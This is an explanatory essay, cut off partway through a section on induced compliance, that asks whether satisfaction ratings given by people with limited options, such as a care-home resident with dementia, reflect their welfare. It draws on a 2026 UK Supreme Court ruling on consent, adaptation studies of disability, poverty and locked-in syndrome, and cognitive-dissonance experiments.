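# Do people's ratings of a constrained situation reflect their welfare?

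## What does a rating measure, and what counts as a constraint?

A rating is any stated evaluation, such as a satisfaction score, a liking score or a choice between two items. Governments collect ratings of people's lives and of the services they use, economists use ratings to compare policies, and companies train AI systems on them. They usually treat ratings as a proxy for welfare (or well-being), meaning how well a life is going for the person who lives it. Ratings are hardest to trust as a proxy when the person had few alternatives to what she is rating. People with few options often say they are satisfied with them, which could be because their lives are going well or because they have stopped expecting much.

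Suppose a woman in her eighties with dementia lives in a care home. A doctor has concluded that she cannot weigh up a decision about where to live, though she knows where she is and can say whether she likes it. The front door has a keypad, only staff know the code, and she goes out only with a staff member. When an interviewer asks her to rate her life there from 0 to 10, she answers 8.

Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) opens with an imaginary but "familiar" case of a woman of 84 who lives behind a keypad door, calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave. Under a 2014 UK ruling, continuous supervision and control over a person who was not free to leave amounted to a deprivation of liberty, even if she was content, and entitled her to independent checks on her confinement. In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for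 Northern Ireland* (2026) overruled that test. A person without legal capacity can now give "valid consent" to confinement by expressing her wishes and feelings, provided she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. Where there is serious doubt, no one may infer consent. Disability charities reacted with alarm, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026). The ruling concerns liberty, which is narrower than welfare, but an answer like the resident's 8 can now affect whether an outsider ever reviews her confinement.

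Many people who receive social care are satisfied with it but have limited control over their daily lives. In England's official survey of adults who receive long-term care through their councils, *Personal social services ASCS report, England*, 88.8% of users in 2024–25 were satisfied with their care, while 34.4% felt they had as much control over their daily life as they wanted. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure includes people who were only "quite satisfied" and the second leaves out anyone who wanted even a little more control. Most of these users (72.5%) receive their care in the community rather than in a care home.

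### Three kinds of rating

An overall satisfaction question asks people to judge their whole life or a whole situation. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) put several standard versions to about 3,000 American adults online, one version per person. The life-satisfaction version asks "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days", from 0 to 10. The ladder version asks people which rung they stand on, from the worst possible life for them at the bottom to the best at the top. The median life-satisfaction answer was 8, so the resident's 8 is a very ordinary score. The median ladder answer was 6, although researchers treat both questions as all-purpose measures. One plausible reason for the difference is that the ladder makes people think of the best life they could have had, while the satisfaction question leaves them to pick their own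 comparison.

A momentary-feeling question asks how a person feels now, felt yesterday, or felt during one episode such as lunch, without asking for an evaluation of anything. The resident could be bored through most of Tuesday and still rate her life in the home an 8, because in rating her life she also thinks of her garden, her daughter's visits and the fall that brought her there.

In a comparison, an interviewer asks which of two options a person would rather have, such as this room or the one upstairs, or this home or a flat with visiting carers. The answer ranks the two options but doesn't show how good the person thinks either one is. Someone who prefers the room upstairs may like both rooms or loathe both. The answer also gives no information about options the interviewer left out.

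People often answer a slightly different question from the one they are asked. Benjamin and colleagues also tried asking how well people had dealt with the circumstances life gave them, which they distinguish from the standard questions. Researchers usually take the standard questions to be about the situation itself, but a resident might answer 8 because she is proud of how she has coped. Respondents in the American survey took a median of 12.6 seconds to answer, which left little time to separate their situation from how well they had dealt with it.

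### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and what a rating would have to measure to reflect welfare depends on which view is right.

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant her experiences are. Momentary ratings, added up over time, come closest to measuring this. Economists have a related notion, "experienced utility", for the flow of a person's experience as she lives through it. For a hedonist, the locked door affects the resident's welfare only by changing how her days feel.

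Preference-satisfaction theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, one that takes in everything the person cares about, though he denies that satisfying preferences constitutes well-being. Many versions of the theory use idealized preferences. Richard Arneson's, which Voorhoeve discusses in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, counts only the self-regarding preferences a person would have after long, calm, fully informed deliberation. Voorhoeve then raises the problem of preferences that change. Paul, a struggling artist, rates the life of a successful banker with a banker's tastes at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If he went to business school and acquired those tastes, he would rate the same life at 1. The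 theory needs some way to decide which rating to use, and the same difficulty arises if the resident would have scored the home at 3 before she moved in.

Objective theories hold that some things, such as friendship, health, knowledge and freedom, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Voorhoeve suggests a public standard of this kind, made up of goods and conditions that people with quite different ideas of welfare can all recognize as valuable. If freedom of movement is one of these goods, the keypad makes the resident's life worse in one respect even if she never walks up to the door.

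### Three kinds of constraint

A constraint is a limit on the options a person has, knows of or can safely take. Her option set is the set of options she could actually choose from when she gave the rating. Constraints can shrink this set in three ways, and each has a different remedy.

Sometimes the alternatives do not exist, as when the resident's old flat has gone and no other home nearby has a vacancy. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes a similar case, which the English Court of Protection decided soon after the Supreme Court ruling. AR, a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism, lived in a supported placement under continuous supervision. He could express preferences, but the evidence did not show that he understood the arrangements well enough to consent to them. The judge held that AR was not deprived of his liberty, given the protective purpose of the restrictions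 and how normal his circumstances were for someone with his needs. The judge also found that no other residential placement was realistic at the time. Whatever rating AR gave, he would have had more options only if a new placement had become available.

Sometimes other options exist, but the person does not know of them. Perhaps the council would pay for carers at her daughter's house and nobody has told her. This is the easiest constraint to test for, since someone can tell her and then ask her to rate her situation again. Surveys may miss it, though. The English social care survey includes a question on whether users have enough choice over their services, and 27.7% said they did not, but the question went only to people receiving care in the community.

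In some cases the person has other options and knows of them, but would be punished for taking them. The resident could ask to move, but she expects that the staff would then be colder to her or that her daughter would be upset. Whether she is right hardly matters for the rating, because a wrong belief about punishment deters her just as much. She may also be punished for *saying* she wants to leave, in which case the constraint also affects the rating she gives. The UK government's guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tells staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent, and asks them to watch for fear of consequences, perceived pressure, sedating medication and a wish not to be a burden.

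Benjamin and colleagues also asked people directly how far they feel that their lives are full of options and possibilities they are free to choose from. The median answer was again 8. But this question measures the options people *feel* they have, so it will miss any they have never heard of.

### A simple model of the answer

A small formula helps to keep the possible meanings of a high rating apart:

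rating = 5 + (state − standard)

The state is how good the person's situation is, on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard is the level she judges it against, which might be her life ten years ago, the lives of other residents or what she has come to expect. The rating is the state minus the standard, plus 5, so a situation that exactly meets the standard is rated at the middle of the scale. A state of 8 judged against a standard of 6 gives a rating of 7, and so does a state of 5 judged against a standard of 3.

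The model is illustrative. Nobody has estimated it, people probably do not subtract when an interviewer asks how they are, and a state of 10 with a standard of 2 would produce a rating of 13, which is off the scale. But the model shows that a rating alone cannot identify both the state and the standard. The resident's 8 fits any pair in which the state exceeds the standard by 3, from a state of 10 and a standard of 7 down to a state of 3 and a standard of 0.

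Suppose that last year she rated her situation 6, when her state was 6 and her standard was 5. Any of at least four different changes would raise that rating to this year's 8.

| What changed | State | Standard | Sincere rating on last year's scale | Rating she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (last year) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Better state | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Lower standard | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
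| Shifted scale | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Insincere report | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

A better state means the home has improved, for example because the food is better or she has made a friend. A lower standard means the home is the same but she has come to expect less of it. A shifted scale, which researchers call scale recalibration, means she now gives an 8 to what she would have called a 6, perhaps because she has seen how badly off other residents are and keeps the low numbers for them. An insincere report means she thinks 6 but says 8 because a member of staff is in the room.

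The first two rows are less separate than they look in the table. If the resident stops comparing the home with her old flat, she may also feel better from day to day, and a hedonist would then say that her state has risen too. Someone with an objective theory of welfare might say that only her standard has changed. So people who accept the same formula can still disagree about what counts as her state, and therefore about whether she is better off. Philosophers discuss a closely related problem under the name "adaptive preference", which means a preference that a person has because other options are, or seem, out of reach.

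### Why economists use satisfaction data, and why some doubt them

Economists have traditionally judged welfare by what people choose rather than by how they rate their situation. If a person takes an apple when she could have had an orange, they infer that she is better off with the apple. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that this method cannot show which *option set* makes a person better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people.

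The function h(x|X) gives a person's happiness when she picks x from the option set X. A rational person picks whatever makes h largest within X. To compare option sets, economists also assume menu independence, meaning that an outcome gives the same happiness whatever else was available. Choices cannot confirm this assumption. Someone might be happiest eating an apple when it is the only option, less happy eating candy when both are available, and least happy eating the apple when she could have had candy. She will pick candy whenever she can, but she would be better off if it were not on offer. Letting her choose between the two option sets may not reveal this. If removing the candy herself would make her feel weak, she will never remove it, even though she would be happier if somebody else did.

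The resident's case is starker because the home is her only option, so we learn nothing from her "choosing" it. We want to know whether she is better off with {home} than with {home, flat}. Having the flat available might make her better off by making the home feel like hers, or worse off by giving her a decision she dreads. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that economists need further assumptions or another kind of data, such as happiness measures, though they still want choices to remain a primary source of evidence.

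They also warn against comparing the happiness of people who chose differently from the same options, because their different choices are a sign that the people differ. Comparisons between care settings have a similar problem. The King's Fund notes that people in residential care reported higher satisfaction in 2023/24 than people in nursing care or community care. The three groups have different needs and arrived by different routes, so the difference may not be an effect of living in a home, and we can learn little from the comparison about how the locked door affects anyone's rating.

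Advocates of satisfaction data also argue that choices depend on what people expect, and that those expectations are often wrong. Ratings given afterwards capture how things turned out, including how far the person adapted. This is only partly an advantage for studying constraint, because adaptation might also make the rating misleading.

The doubts come from studies that compare ratings with choices. In a 2014 study by Benjamin and colleagues, graduating medical students reported how they had just ranked residency programs (hospital training posts) and predicted their own well-being in each. They usually chose the program they expected to be happiest in, but with systematic exceptions. Prestige, location, stress and career prospects helped to explain the choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being. To test whether students were accepting a few bad years for the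 sake of a good career, the researchers also asked them to predict their happiness in each later stage of life. Including these predictions made the discrepancies only slightly smaller.

Benjamin and colleagues treat a rating as a weighted sum over areas of life, periods of time and people, and their 2021 survey asked respondents what weights they had used. None of the questions closely tracked a whole lifetime or the future. The standard ones mostly reflected the present, with some of the past mixed in. Respondents put the most weight on themselves and the next most on their immediate family, so the resident's 8 may include her daughter's relief that she is safe. Introspection is a weak way to measure these weights, though the reported weights did correlate with the trade-offs people make in hypothetical choices.

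The researchers interpret the earlier studies as showing that ratings carry substantial information about preferences but don't fully match what people would choose on reflection. How much that matters depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist need not mind if people sometimes choose prestige over happiness, but on a preference theory the mismatch is a flaw in the data. On either theory, the students' ranking of programs gave the researchers a choice to compare with the ratings, whereas the resident has no list of options to rank.

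## How far do people adapt to limited options?

Suppose the resident rated her life in the care home 3 in the week she arrived and 8 two years later, although the room, the staff and the locked door had stayed the same. Hedonic adaptation, the return of feelings toward their earlier level after circumstances change, could explain some of that rise. Researchers have tracked people's ratings after they lost their health, jobs or income, and the recoveries differ widely. Estimates for disability range from almost no recovery to recovery of more than half the initial loss, while people who become poor seem to recover very little.

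### How a rating rises while the situation stays the same

At least three processes could raise the resident's rating, and they can all happen at once.

Her feelings could fade, so that the keypad upsets her every time she passes it in the first week, but a year later she hardly notices it. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, describe a theory by the economists Rayo and Becker, who compare this to the way the eye adjusts to a change in light.

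Her aspirations could fall. She arrived wanting to cook her own meals and walk to the shops, and since neither will happen, she stops judging her days by them. The economist Amartya Sen worried about this process in particular. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) quotes a passage in which he writes that people in longstanding deprivation often try to "take pleasure in small mercies" and cut their desires down to what seems realistic.

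She could also start paying more attention to what is still possible. If she thinks less about her old flat and more about the garden and her daughter's visits, the garden and the visits count for more when someone asks about her life. The psychologists Wilson and Gilbert, whose account Oswald and Powdthavee also describe, think people learn to change what they attend to, and that an event affects them less once they have made sense of it.

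The formula from the previous section, rating = 5 + (state − standard), shows how the three could add up. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | State | Standard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Feelings fade | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Aspirations fall | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Attention moves | 7 | 4 | 8 |

For a hedonist, three of the five points are a real gain, and the two that come from lower aspirations count only if wanting less also made her feel better.

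If feelings fade only because time passes, two people who have lived with the same restriction for the same length of time should recover equally well. If recovery instead depends on giving up the alternative, someone who still expects a way out should recover less.

### Permanent and reversible colostomies

A colostomy brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, so waste collects in a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, but surgeons can reverse others. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) used this difference to test whether hope hinders adaptation.

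The researchers approached 107 patients at the University of Michigan Medical Center who had just had a colostomy or an ileostomy, a similar operation on the small intestine. Of these, 96 were eligible and 74 returned the first survey. Three did not know whether their operation was reversible, which left 30 patients with permanent operations and 41 with reversible ones. The researchers sent surveys one week, one month and six months after the patients left hospital.

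Each survey asked patients for two overall ratings. One was the ladder from 0 to 10. The other was a life-satisfaction scale, on which patients rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". The researchers ignored one of the scale's five statements, about changing nothing if one could live one's life over, because it would have an unusual meaning for a person with a new disability.

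| Patients | Life satisfaction, 1 week | Life satisfaction, 6 months | Ladder, 1 week | Ladder, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The permanent patients' ratings rose significantly on both measures, with effect sizes of 0.32 for life satisfaction and 0.62 for the ladder. The reversible patients' ratings fell, but not significantly on either measure, so it is safer to conclude that their ratings did not improve than that hope made them less happy.

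The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags, and in both groups symptoms bothered patients slightly more over time. So the permanent patients' rise in satisfaction cannot be explained by their colostomies becoming easier to live with. Time alone cannot explain the difference between the groups either, since both had lived with a colostomy for equally long.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might interfere with adaptation. Accepting a loss is painful, so people may put it off while there is a chance they won't have to. They may also see little point in adjusting to something that could be gone in a few months. And they may compare the present with the recovery they expect, which keeps the standard in the formula high. If any of these explanations is right, taking an option away from someone could raise her rating without improving anything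 else in her life.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Patients were not assigned to the two groups at random. Cancer was the reason for the operation for 18 of the 30 patients in the permanent group but only 7 of the 41 in the reversible group, and women made up 53% of the permanent group but 27% of the reversible group. The researchers adjusted for sex, cause and symptoms, but adjustments are rough with so few patients. They also had no ratings from before the surgery, so they could show that ratings rose from one week after patients left hospital, which was probably a low point, but not whether ratings returned to their level before surgery.

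A bigger worry is that the reversible patients who remained at six months may not have been typical. By then, 13 of the reversible patients reported that their colostomy had been undone, and the researchers treated their later scores as missing. Only 33 patients, 19 permanent and 14 reversible, gave usable ratings both at the start and at six months. An analysis of those 33 found the same pattern, and the patients who dropped out had started with similar ratings to those who stayed. But the 14 were still waiting for a reversal. Some may have had complications or a postponed operation, so disappointment rather than hope could have kept their ratings down. Similar ratings at the start cannot rule this out, because the disappointment would have come later.

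*After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) found no significant difference between patients with permanent and reversible colostomies on a broader measure, which combined life satisfaction, a rating of quality of life, and how calm, energetic and depressed the patients felt. These appear to be largely the same people as in the original study, since the researchers approached the same number of patients at the same hospital. Hope might affect how people evaluate their lives more than how they feel from day to day, or the original difference might have been partly luck. The samples are too small to tell.

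### What newly disabled patients expect

Healthy people who imagine a serious disability usually underestimate how well they would adapt. This is one reason to be careful about dismissing a disabled person's high rating as unbelievable. Peeters and colleagues found that people who had just become disabled instead overestimated how well they would adapt.

In their first study, 54 people who had recently lost a limb rated their well-being and predicted what it would be three months later. Among the 32 with complete answers, average well-being was 56.2 on a 0-to-100 scale at the start. They expected it to rise to 63.4, but three months later it was 56.1. They also expected better health and physical functioning, but neither improved significantly. The first survey came about six weeks after surgery on average, so patients may already have adapted somewhat, and they may have expected the early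 pace to continue.

The colostomy patients expected their well-being to rise by about ten points in the first month. It rose by about four, but at the end of the month they remembered a rise of about nine. People seem to have a theory of how recovery goes, and to use it both to predict how they will feel and to recall how they felt. If the resident says she has grown to like the home, she may be describing how she thinks people settle in. Comparing an earlier rating with a current one would give better evidence of adaptation than her memory.

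### Disability in national panels

Panel surveys interview the same people every year, so they can include ratings from both before and after someone became disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee used the British Household Panel Survey, which asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. They counted people as disabled if they were too ill or impaired to work, and as severely disabled if they were also unable to do at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs or dressing.

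Sixty-one people who became disabled had rated their satisfaction for at least five years in a row. Their average rating was about 4.8 in each of the two years before they first reported the disability, 3.7 in the year they reported it, and 4.1 two years later. They had therefore recovered a little over a third of the loss, though the margins of error are large. Even before they reported the disability, their satisfaction was below the average of 5.28 for people without one. Some had probably been getting ill for years, so the drop from 4.8 may understate what they had lost.

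Oswald and Powdthavee then used the wider sample to estimate how much lower satisfaction is for someone in the first year of a disability and for someone who had also been disabled in all three previous years. The estimates depend on the statistical model.

| Model and severity | Shortfall, newly disabled | Shortfall, disabled for the past three years too | Implied recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects, moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | about 50% |
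| Fixed effects, severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | just over 30% |
| Random effects, moderate | 0.63 | 0.77 | none |
| Random effects, severe | 0.96 | 1.06 | none |

A fixed-effects model compares each person's ratings with their own ratings in other years. A random-effects model also uses differences between people. If people with long histories of disability were less satisfied to begin with, for instance because they were poorer, a random-effects model can make that difference look like a failure to recover. Adaptation is a change within one person, so the fixed-effects estimates seem the better guide, but they are not very stable. When Oswald and Powdthavee kept only people who answered in every year, estimated recovery from severe disability rose above 60%, and they could no longer reject full recovery from moderate disability.

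The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British and German panels and concluded in 2007 that people hardly adapt to disability. He found that happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations at onset and recovered little afterwards. Oswald and Powdthavee think his methods, which resemble a random-effects model, explain most of the disagreement, but they say they could not fully resolve it. Estimates from the same surveys therefore range from almost no adaptation to well over half. Nearly all researchers agree that severe disability causes a lasting drop in ratings.

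The conference abstract *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) compares lasting disabilities with short-lived ones. The study followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who at first had no trouble with basic daily activities, such as washing and dressing, and later had trouble with at least one. Well-being returned to its initial level when the trouble was short-lived, but when it persisted, well-being fell sharply and people adapted much less.

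This seems to be the reverse of the colostomy result because the "temporary" patients in the two studies were in different positions. The older Europeans with a temporary disability had got better, so their ratings recovered too, whereas the reversible colostomy patients still had their bags. The European result shows that an average over everyone who becomes disabled can easily overstate adaptation, because it includes people who are no longer disabled.

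Kohler and Vanhoutte also found that life satisfaction changed least. It worsened by 0.11 standard deviations at the onset of disability, compared with 0.23 for a broader quality-of-life scale and 0.27 for depression. A survey with only a life-satisfaction question would have picked up less than half the change found in the depression measure.

### Unemployment, income and poverty

Unemployment is the usual exception to the claim that people get used to things. According to Clark and colleagues, earlier panel studies found that people adapted to many life events but not to unemployment, and the well-being of people still out of work did not depend on how long they had been unemployed. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* (2024) quotes the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, who found that people adapted completely to marriage but only partly to unemployment and severe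 disability, even after many years.

Some apparent adaptation to losing a job may come from finding another one. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* compares Americans by how long ago they lost a job. Men who had lost a job one or two years earlier placed themselves about 0.56 rungs lower on the ladder than other men, and the gap was smaller for those who had lost one longer ago. That pattern disappeared once the analysis controlled for marital status, income and current employment. Women reported more sadness, stress and pain in the first two years, and these differences also shrank with time. The survey did not follow the same people over the years, so it gives weaker evidence about adaptation than a panel would.

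People seem to adapt more to rises in income than to falls. Take three people who each earn £20,000 a year. One has always earned that much, one used to earn £30,000 and one used to earn £10,000. If people adapted fully to any change, all three would be equally satisfied with their finances. In ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey, people whose income had fallen over more than a year were less satisfied than people whose income had stayed constant, while those whose income had risen were no more satisfied. Over a single year, however, people with rising incomes, like those with falling incomes, were less satisfied than people with steady incomes, which adaptation does not obviously explain.

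Clark and colleagues cite a German study that found complete adaptation to income changes within four years. They point out that most of those changes were not falls into poverty, so people could adapt completely on average even if the poor did not adapt at all.

"Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data" tests whether people get used to being poor, using about 440,000 yearly answers from almost 54,000 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel between 1985 and 2012. It counts someone as poor if her household's income, adjusted for its size, was below 60% of the national median. The same person rated her life satisfaction 0.14 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, in years when she was just below the poverty line than in years when she was not poor. At half the poverty line the shortfall was 0.35 points, about as large as the drop that follows separation from a spouse. There was very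 little sign that satisfaction recovered the longer a spell of poverty lasted.

That is good evidence against the idea that people who become poor soon stop minding. It is weaker evidence that one person's rating will show that she is poor. Average satisfaction in the sample was close to 7, so even a person at half the poverty line would typically answer between 6 and 7, which doesn't suggest hardship. The estimates hold employment and marital status constant, so they leave out any harm from the job loss or separation that made a person poor. Even so, a poor person can give a fairly high rating without having adapted to poverty.

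### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed and usually unable to speak. The most common cause is a stroke in the brainstem. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. They have fewer options than almost anyone else, yet they rate their situation surprisingly highly.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied (54%), and 65 gave answers complete enough to use. They rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the syndrome. Forty-seven of the 65 (72%) rated their lives 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy, and the median rating in this group was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

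The researchers chose this scale to limit the effect of falling aspirations. A resident asked for a number from 0 to 10 can compare herself with other residents, but these respondents had to compare the present with the best time they could remember. A +3 is therefore harder to explain by low standards. Memories can also change, but if patients remember their earlier lives as better than they were, as some people with paraplegia seem to, their ratings would be too low.

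The missing answers are a bigger problem. The share of happy members would be 28% (47 of 168) if all 103 members without usable answers were unhappy, and 89% if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases push the published figure up. Those who replied but left out the quality-of-life questions had more pain and less education than those who answered them. Respondents also needed a carer's help to communicate their answers, which makes it awkward to report being miserable.

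Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were more likely to be happy. This could be because people adapt gradually or because unhappy patients died sooner. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy group. Perhaps the happy patients who didn't want this feared surviving with even worse damage, or perhaps people can rate their life now as good without wanting much more of it.

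Even if most respondents had adapted to the syndrome as a whole, their ratings still varied with what they could do. Happiness was more common among those who had recovered some speech, and unhappiness was more common among those dissatisfied with their mobility in the community or their recreation.

*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed members of the same association over six years. Of the 197 people sent questionnaires in 2007, 67 replied, and 39 of those replied again in 2013. Only 30 people gave a well-being score both times. The score was unchanged for 10 of them and had improved for 11, so 70% were stable or better. Those who relied on a yes-no code gave lower ratings in 2013 than those who did not, though the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for suicidal thoughts. The study shows that high ratings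 can last, but respondents had typically been locked in for seven years when it began, so it reveals little about how they arrived at those ratings. It also reveals nothing about the 85% of those invited who did not give two scores.

### People who never had the option

Nearly all of this research is about people who lost something. It applies well to the resident, who had her own flat until her eighties. It applies much less well to a woman whose family taught her from childhood that she could never take a job, or to someone who has lived under supervision since he was a small boy. Neither had an earlier, freer life, so there is no drop or recovery in their ratings to measure.

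In the formula, a woman with a state of 4 and a standard of 1 rates her life 8, and she gives the same rating every year if neither number changes. A fixed-effects model estimates the effect of a constraint only from people whose constraint changes, so her ratings add nothing to that estimate. This limits what the German poverty results can show about Sen's worry. He wrote about people who had been deprived for a long time, often in countries much poorer than Germany, while Clark and colleagues looked mainly for adaptation after people entered poverty.

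Researchers can still compare people who have always lived under a constraint with people who never have. In the British panel, 129 people were disabled in every year and rated their lives about 4.3 on average, against about 5.3 for the 13,776 people who never reported a disability. So people with long-term disabilities do not generally rate their lives as highly as people without disabilities. But most of the disabled group had probably lived without a disability at some point before the survey began, and the two groups also differ in age, income and other ways. If the disabled group also judged their lives by a lower standard, the one-point gap would understate how much worse their situation was.

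The income findings suggest that the ratings of people who never had an option may be harder to interpret than those of people who lost it. If standards rise easily after a gain but fall slowly after a loss, someone who has lost her freedom will keep comparing her life with the freer one, so her rating will stay lower, while someone who was never free has no such comparison to make. Evidence that people adapt only partly to a loss would then be a poor guide to how far low expectations raise the ratings of people who never had the option. This inference is based on satisfaction with income and may not apply to freedom of movement or choice of career.

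Panel studies also rarely isolate a loss of options. Disability often brings pain, and unemployment takes away income and company as well as choices. Researchers therefore cannot easily tell from a survey how much of the drop in ratings, or of the recovery, comes from having fewer options. Random assignment would help. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to colostomies, but they have imposed milder restrictions in experiments.

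## Does dissonance make people like what they cannot leave?

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs, attitudes or actions conflict, and they may reduce it by changing an attitude. It seems like an obvious explanation for the resident's rating of 8. She did not want to live in the home but cannot leave, so she may have changed her mind about it.

But classic dissonance theory doesn't predict this. Leon Festinger published the theory in 1957, and many of the psychologists who developed it came to think that people change their attitudes only when they feel they acted freely. In early experiments, people argued for something they disagreed with in return for a small or a large payment. In theory, a large payment gives them a good excuse, so they have no need to change their minds. Being forced is an even better excuse, because the resident can tell herself that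 other people put her in the home, so living there does not conflict with anything she chose. On this version of the theory, a woman who picked the home herself and then had doubts has much more reason to talk herself into liking it than a woman whom others placed there.

Dissonance can therefore explain people's contentment with a forced situation only if the classic theory is wrong about the role of choice, or if people also rationalize things they never chose.

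### Do people like things more because they chose them?

Many constraints begin with a choice. A man might pick one of two similar care homes and then find it very hard to move. If choosing the home makes him like it more, his rating will rise without any change in the home.

Jack Brehm tested this idea in 1956 with the free-choice experiment. A participant rates a set of items, such as records or posters, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. Typically, her rating of the chosen item goes up and her rating of the rejected item goes down, a pattern known as the spreading of alternatives. According to dissonance theory, she is uncomfortable about her decision because the rejected item had some good points and the chosen item had some bad ones, and she stays uncomfortable until she changes her view of both. Researchers later ran versions with amnesia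 patients, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the experiment would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so two items with the same rating are often not equally liked. When a participant chooses between them, she reveals which one she already prefers, and she will probably rate that one higher next time.

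Suppose a woman is choosing a picture for her room. Her true liking is 6 for a picture of a harbour and 8 for one of a garden, and neither changes. Each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. In a quarter of cases she will overrate the harbour and underrate the garden, so both get a 7. A researcher sees the tie and asks her to choose, and she picks the garden. When she rates the pictures again, four outcomes are equally likely.

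| Second rating, harbour (rejected) | Second rating, garden (chosen) | Change in harbour | Change in garden | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

The average spread is 2 points, although choosing the garden had no effect on her. If her choices were noisy too, so that she picked the garden only three times out of four, the average spread would be 1 point. If she chose by tossing a coin, the average spread would be zero, because her choice would not depend on what she likes.

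Adding a control group that rates everything twice without choosing does not necessarily solve the problem. To make the groups comparable, researchers often excluded people who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of participants on average. These people's ratings of the two items would probably have moved closer together. The control group still contained people like them, so it showed less spreading.

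Dissonance theorists can no longer point to greater spreading after hard choices than after easy ones as support for their theory, because the same pattern can appear when preferences never change. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants with fixed true preferences. Choices between equally rated items produced clear spreading, while choices between a liked and a disliked item produced hardly any, because when one item is rated much higher, the choice adds little to what the researcher already knows.

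One way to correct for this is to have some participants rate everything twice *before* they choose, so that any spreading between their two ratings cannot be an effect of the choice. Chen and Risen found spreading in this order too. Researchers can then test whether spreading is greater when the choice comes between the ratings. Others have used deception to assign choices at random, for example by telling participants that they had made a choice subliminally when a computer had made it.

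Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that used corrected designs, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence of publication bias. The studies were small, averaging about 51 participants, and methods for detecting publication bias can miss it. But this is fairly good evidence that choosing something makes people rate it modestly higher.

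*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no such effect in a test with real money. Participants, recruited online in the UK, first chose between a lottery, A, and an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse. The researchers assigned the alternative at random, so anyone who wanted more money would choose A when the alternative was worse and reject it when the alternative was better. Participants then chose between A and a new lottery, B, where neither was plainly better. If choosing A had made people like it more, those who had chosen it should have preferred it to B more often than those who had rejected it. But the two groups chose A almost equally often. The sample was large, and the researchers preregistered the experiment, fixing their plan before they collected data.

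The two results are compatible. Someone who picks the plainly better lottery gives up nothing she wanted, so she has no dissonance to reduce. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that choices with trade-offs are a separate question. They also measured later choices rather than ratings. Choosing a care home may make a man rate it higher without making him any more likely to choose it over a third home. That would be a problem for anyone who uses ratings to measure welfare, because the man's rating would have risen while his preferences between homes stayed the same.

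This applies to people who picked one of several similar options and then got stuck with it, which might describe many jobs, tenancies and marriages. None of it applies directly to a resident who never chose.

### Does it matter whether people felt free?

The induced-compliance experiment tests the role of choice more directly. Researchers get people to argue for something they oppose, and vary how free the participants feel to refuse. A student who opposes higher tuition fees might write an essay in favour of them. If she knew she could refuse, she has no excuse for arguing against her own views, so she should become more favourable to the fees. If someone simply told her to write the essay, her view should change less.

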